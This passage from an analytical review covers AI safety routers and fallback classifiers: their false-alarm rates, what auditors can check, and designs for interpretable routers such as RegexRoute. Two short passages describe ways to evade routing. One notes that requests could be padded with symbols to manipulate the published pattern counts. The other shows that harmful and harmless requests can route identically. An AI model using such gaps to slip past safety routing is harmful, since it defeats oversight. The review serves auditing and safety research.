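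If the mix of requests was the same in both tests, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks involved requests that the new classifier lets through. If the new classifier works as intended, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standards. The figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are unnecessary or how many dangerous requests the new version misses. Anthropic reports only that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

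### How often a flag is right

False alarms can outnumber correct flags here too, as they would with RouteScan. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of requests are risky, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 4% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 3,960 | 4,910 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 95,040 | 95,090 |
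| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 4,910 flagged requests are risky, or about 19%. With $p$ for the share of requests that are risky, $t$ for the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

$$P(\text{risky} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

A fallback notice is therefore weak evidence that a request was dangerous.

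A figure of 19% doesn't prove that the developer set the threshold badly. Suppose missing a risky request does $c_m$ of harm and rerouting a harmless one does $c_f$. Rerouting a request with probability $r$ of being risky is worthwhile when $r\,c_m$ is greater than $(1-r)\,c_f$, or

$$r > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should reroute any request with more than a 1% chance of being risky. This threshold is the closest thing in the system to a weight on safety relative to helpfulness. Rerouting to a capable model does less harm than refusing, which lowers $c_f$ and justifies a lower threshold. Anthropic argues this way for accepting false alarms, but it doesn't quantify the harm of either error in its explanation of the biology safeguards.

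The overall fallback rate isn't enough to work out how often fallbacks are justified. WinBuzzer reported in June that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. In the example, 4.9% of requests trigger one. If 3% of requests were risky instead of 1%, and the false-alarm rate were 2.1% instead of 4%, the fallback rate would still be 4.9%, but about 58% of flags would be correct.

An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 80% of the requests in the example come from the general public, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 20% come from biologists, with a rate of 12%. If 1% of requests in each group are risky, the overall false-alarm rate is still 4%, but about 32% of flags on the public's requests are correct, compared with 7% of flags on the biologists' requests.

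### What an outsider can check

Auditors can answer only some of their questions from the companies' disclosures. The table compares what a user or developer could learn about a single request.

| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Codex, April 2026 | Claude apps, October 2026 | Claude API, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a switch happened | Only by asking | Yes, from a notice | Yes, from a notice | Yes, from the usage record |
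| Which model answered | Only by asking | Yes, from the logs | Yes, from a label | Yes, from the response |
| Which kind of risk the system flagged | No | Cybersecurity | Anthropic lists the possible categories | Usually, from the reason code |
| Which words caused the flag | No | No | No | No |

None of these systems identifies which text led to the routing decision. A router built from explicit text features could do so, but these systems disclose only the category. This omission matters most when the classifier also reads files and search results, because the user may not know which document to check. Even with every document, an outsider may not be able to reproduce the decision, because it may also depend on the account. Anthropic says its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5 are starting to take into account how much it trusts an account, and organizations that pass its verification programs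 face fewer restrictions.

An outsider can try to infer why a router switched models by comparing similar requests. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* compares two requests to condense an earlier reply, both made during OpenAI's 2025 test. The selected model answered the plain request, but the router sent the other, which began with praise and addressed the chatbot by a personal name, to the safety model. Lex concluded, plausibly, that the emotional framing had triggered the switch. However, the requests also differed in other wording, and the praise and the name were added together. Separating these possible causes would take more closely matched pairs, and repeated trials in case the router changed during the test.

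Error rates are even harder to check from outside. Anthropic has published one comparison, on its help page for Fable 5, where it states that its false-positive rates as of September 2026 are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development. This implies they are higher for cybersecurity, but the page gives no rates for any category or group of users. A user who gets a fallback notice learns of one possible false alarm, but no notice appears when the classifier misses a request it should have flagged.

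To measure both kinds of error, an auditor would need independent experts to judge a random sample of flagged requests and another of unflagged ones. The unflagged sample would have to be large. In the example, only about one in 1,900 unflagged requests is risky, so the experts would have to read about 5,700 to have a 95% chance of finding even one risky request.

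## Routers designed to be readable

Any explanation of an ordinary router after training is only approximate, as the expert descriptions in *RouterInterp* showed. Even the reward-model gates trained with sparsity and diversity terms had to be interpreted this way. Some researchers have instead restricted the router from the start so that a person can follow its selection rule.

### Sending each token to the nearest anchor

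Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave every expert in a small language model a reference vector, which they call a semantic anchor. The router scores an expert by the cosine of the angle between its anchor $a_i$ and the token's activation $x$:

$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{x\cdot a_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

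The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The factor $\tau$, which settled at about 9.7 during training, controls how strongly the weights favor the closest anchor. The router then applies a softmax and a top-k rule as usual. The model has four layers of 256 experts and runs four experts per token.

This rule is closer to a linear router's than Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest when they contrast it with that router's opaque weights. A linear router's score is the same cosine multiplied by the lengths of the input $x$ and the expert's vector. The length of $x$ is the same for every expert, so only the length of the expert's vector can make the two rankings differ. In the four-expert example with input (1, 2), expert 2 has a linear score of 1.0 and expert 3 has 0.5. Tripling the length of expert 3's vector raises its score to 1.5, ahead of expert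 2, but its cosine stays at 0.32, below expert 2's 0.45.

Cosine routing therefore removes one hidden influence on the ranking, but it doesn't give the anchor a meaning. An anchor is a list of 512 numbers, and Ternovtsii and Bilak interpret it by looking at which tokens the expert receives, a method that works for any router.

### One sentence, word by word

The worked example is the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." The table shows the first-choice expert in the model's first layer for nine of the sentence's words.

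| Word | Weight | Tokens typical of that expert |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.95 | film, Qu, movie |
| released | 0.89 | recorded, released, built |
| December | 0.74 | August, September, July |
| and | 0.69 | and, but, or |
| in | 0.50 | in, on, during |
| received | 0.76 | Dr, considered, season |
| 1995 | 0.56 | Tri, cost, red |
| positive | 0.81 | is, Bell, Mah |
| reviews | 0.72 | a hyphen, und, % |

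The first five rows make sense, but the last four don't. "Positive" went to an expert for "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and its second-ranked expert, with a weight of 0.19, was the one for names of months. In all nine cases, we can trace the routing to the anchor with the highest cosine, but this explains very little about why "positive" went where it did.

The example also lists only two experts per word, with weights that sum to one, although the trained model normally runs four.

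To judge the experts more systematically, Ternovtsii and Bilak showed three language models the ten most characteristic tokens of nearly every expert, both in this model and in a matching one with a linear router. The language models classed 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, meaning that they handle punctuation, suffixes or function words, 18% to 37% as semantic, and the rest as mixed. The split and the scores for how coherent each expert's tokens were came out about the same for both routers, so cosine routing did not produce more meaningful experts.

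Cosine routing also had little effect on perplexity. Under one training schedule, perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing. Under another, cosine routing was slightly better, at 12.52 against 12.57. The routing step takes about three times as much computation with cosine routing, but it is a small part of the total.

### Experts small enough to decode

A month later the same researchers made the experts themselves simpler. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, use a model with eight layers of 1,024 tiny experts. The router first compresses each activation to 64 numbers and then compares it with the experts' reference vectors, here called centroids. Each expert reads the activation $h$ along one direction, $d_i$, and writes along one other direction, $u_i$:

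$$\Delta_i(h) = \text{SiLU}(d_i\cdot h)\;u_i$$

The SiLU function passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. Because an expert can write in only one direction, multiplying $u_i$ by the model's output matrix gives a list of the words that expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

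Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top words of all 8,192 experts and found that about 15% are clear specialists. Another 8% turn one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into suffixes. A further 12% handle very common tokens and stray formatting, and the remaining 65% are mixed. These results are less favorable than the paper's description of its experts as "monosemantic by construction" (each having a single meaning), because a single direction can still promote unrelated words.

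This decoding uses the expert's output vector, not its centroid, so it should work just as well on equally small experts behind a linear router. The experts' small size therefore probably contributes more to readability than the geometric rule does.

The companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), found that geometric routing gave worse perplexity than a linear router with over five times as many routing parameters (33.93 versus 32.76). With equal numbers of parameters, the gap shrank to about 1.2%. The tiny experts may hurt perplexity more than the routing does. A conventional model with the same total number of parameters reached 29.36, though it used about 93 times as much computation per token in the layers that the experts replace.

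Ternovtsii and Bilak also trained a version with fixed random centroids, and its perplexity was only 35.03. The experts had adapted to arbitrary reference points. Every decision in that model can still be traced to the nearest centroids, even though training never changed them.

A dictionary of experts also doesn't carry over from one training run to the next. When the researchers matched each expert with its closest counterpart in a second run, each pair's lists of 20 top words overlapped by the equivalent of about five words on average.

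### The best case and the usual one

In *Geometric Routing*, Ternovtsii and Bilak gave a model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and removed the expert with the highest weight in each layer, one layer at a time. Removing expert 420 in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%.

This was the largest reported effect of removing one expert. The model's predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.468. The average across prompts for the same layer was 0.162, and that layer was one of the two most affected. The example also doesn't test the decoded labels, because the paper gives no label for expert 420. The medical expert it lists for layer 6, which promotes "pain", "disease" and "surgery", is number 224.

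Other experiments did start from labeled experts. The researchers either pushed the router toward an expert's centroid or blocked it from choosing that expert. The table shows the relative change in the probability of words from the expert's category, on prompts chosen to suit that category.

| Category | Steering toward an expert (%) | Blocking an expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +191 | −33.7 |
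| Numbers | +63 | 0.0 |
| Places | +41 | −23.2 |
| Connectives, such as "moreover" | +7 | −0.4 |

Blocking the experts had almost no effect in two of the four categories because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. An expert can promote number words without being selected when the model is about to write a number.

As a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts, which changed nothing. This comparison is weak because a token uses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, so a random expert would be running only about 1% of the time. Blocking a random expert that was running would be a fairer test.

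On a wider set of prompts, steering toward time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%. For six other categories, the effects ranged from 3% for social words to 71% for emotional ones, with 20% for military and 19% for legal words. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that safety-relevant content may be spread over more experts. They also steered a model with a linear router and raised the probability of place words by 293%, so a router doesn't need readable geometry to be controllable.

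### Replacing the encoder with text patterns

Most request-level routers turn a request into an embedding, a vector computed by a neural network, and use it to choose a model. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the embedding with 128 counts of matches to regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One pattern in their system, RegexRoute, matches any digit, so the text "Add 17 and 8." gets a count of 3 for that pattern.

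They obtained the patterns in four steps:

1. Run about 20,000 public documents through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and record which of 16,384 SAE features are active.
2. Group features that tend to vary together across documents into 128 families.
3. Give Claude Opus 5 a description of each family, and have it write three patterns that match the family's typical text.
4. Check how well each pattern's counts rank the documents by the family's activity, return the scores to Claude for three more attempts, and keep the best of the six.

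The SAE is then no longer needed. A set of decision trees, trained on how well each candidate model answered past questions, uses the 128 counts to predict each model's score. The router picks the model with the highest predicted score.

RegexRoute's choices scored an average of 76.43% across four benchmarks, compared with 74.92% to 76.41% for ten neural encoders. The lead over the best encoder is too small to matter, but matching it is notable because RegexRoute's patterns need no neural network when the router runs. Always using the best single model scored 73.50%, so routing added at most three points.

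The benchmarks may be unusually easy to route by surface features. Lu, Zhang and colleagues removed the standard instructions that identify each question's source, but the counts still separated the sources well. Of the 20 test questions that the trees treated as most similar to a given question, 68% came from the same source dataset, compared with 18% for random pairs. The router may partly be detecting the kind of test a question came from. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), from much the same group, offers a related reason why simple counts are enough. It finds that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and are poor at predicting which will succeed on a hard question.

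### Robustness to rewording

To test how easy it is to disrupt patterns that count characters, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had another language model rewrite the test questions in four ways, and separately corrupted letters at random. The table compares RegexRoute with two neural encoders.

| Test questions | RegexRoute (%) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | E5-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.43 | 76.33 | 74.92 |
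| Misspelled | 76.43 | 75.80 | 74.50 |
| Synonyms | 75.74 | 75.28 | 74.40 |
| Restructured sentences | 75.41 | 75.71 | 74.63 |
| Paraphrased | 74.92 | 75.18 | 74.50 |
| 30% of letters corrupted | 75.00 | 74.05 | 73.85 |

RegexRoute had the highest average over the four kinds of rewriting, but the Qwen encoder did better on restructured and paraphrased questions. A loss of 1.5 points from paraphrasing is also substantial, since it is about half of RegexRoute's gain over the best single model.

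The test measures whether the chosen model had answered the original question well, not whether the choice stayed the same. A router could switch models on many reworded questions without losing accuracy, as long as the models were about equally good. The number of switches matters more to an auditor who wants similar requests to get similar treatment. The researchers also did not test deliberate manipulation, although anyone can read the published patterns and add symbols to a request to change its counts.

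### Readable inputs, unreadable combinations

Each of RegexRoute's counts is easy to check, but the final decision combines 100 or 300 trees. Lu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a single tree with at most 128 endpoints, which a person could follow from top to bottom. It scored 75.17%, losing 1.3 of the 2.9 points RegexRoute had gained over the best single model. Making the decision readable therefore lowers accuracy more than the headline comparison implies.

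The patterns' names can also mislead. One is called "sports_cap_num_weighted", but it counts every word, and counts short numbers and most capitalized words twice. The phrase "the trial of 12 patients in Boston" has seven words and scores 9, though it has nothing to do with sport. A pattern named for legal and formal text also counts any lowercase word of nine or more letters. The names came from the SAE families that the patterns were meant to imitate, but on new documents, a pattern and its family ranked only about three-quarters of document pairs in the same order.

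Some patterns are duplicates, including five identical searches for capitalized words and three that count digits. Dividing credit for a decision among the 128 features would therefore split the influence of capital letters across several of them, much as correlated scores split the weights in ArmoRM.

*LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) bases its router on features that people chose, such as the type of task, the subject, the number of reasoning steps and the expected form of the answer. The router reached 89.2% of the quality of an ideal router that always picks the best model, at about a third of the cost of sending everything to GPT-4. In the paper's example, a multiple-choice question about simple cells gets a complexity score of 0.40, two reasoning steps and the domain "cell biology", and the router correctly picks Mixtral.

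These names are closer to the reasons a person might give than a count of semicolons is. But LLMRank's network also receives an ordinary embedding of the whole request, so it can choose a model using information that none of the named features contains. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes this kind of bypass in other systems built on named concepts. Agrawal and Gupta write that feature attributions explain the router's decisions, but they report no attribution values and no test without the embedding. They explain the example by saying that the question requires knowledge of biology, but that doesn't explain why the router chose Mixtral over the ten other models.

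*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to predict named concepts from a software question and a second network to choose a model using only those predictions. The system performed as well as a comparable black-box router in most cost settings. Changing only the programming language in the list of concepts raised the chance of selecting one of the three best models for the new language by 37 percentage points, so this concept influences the choice.

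Routesplain's term "complexity" can be misleading, because it means the share of the tested models that failed on a question. Replacing the predicted complexity with the true value raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%, but nobody can know the true value until the models have answered.

### What a readable rule leaves unread

A readable rule can explain why a component ran but not what it then did. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge this limit for their anchors, since each expert in that model is still an ordinary two-layer network. Their tiny experts reduce the problem, but most of them remain mixed. Request-level routers leave more unexplained. A high count of mathematical symbols may explain why RegexRoute predicted that one model would do better than another, but it doesn't make the chosen model any easier to inspect.

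None of these designs has been tested on conflicts between values. The two language models were trained on Wikipedia and web text and had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the request routers chose models by accuracy and cost. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) finds that commercial routers often fail to detect even how difficult a request is, and difficulty is much easier to define than honesty or caution.

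RegexRoute's instructions to Claude ruled out ordinary vocabulary, so its patterns respond to the form of words and not their meaning. "How can I poison my neighbor's dog?" and "How can I rescue my neighbor's dog?" differ only in one word, which has six lowercase letters in both, so they should produce the same 128 counts and go to the same model. An auditor could find this blind spot by reading the patterns, without running the system, which isn't possible with a neural encoder.
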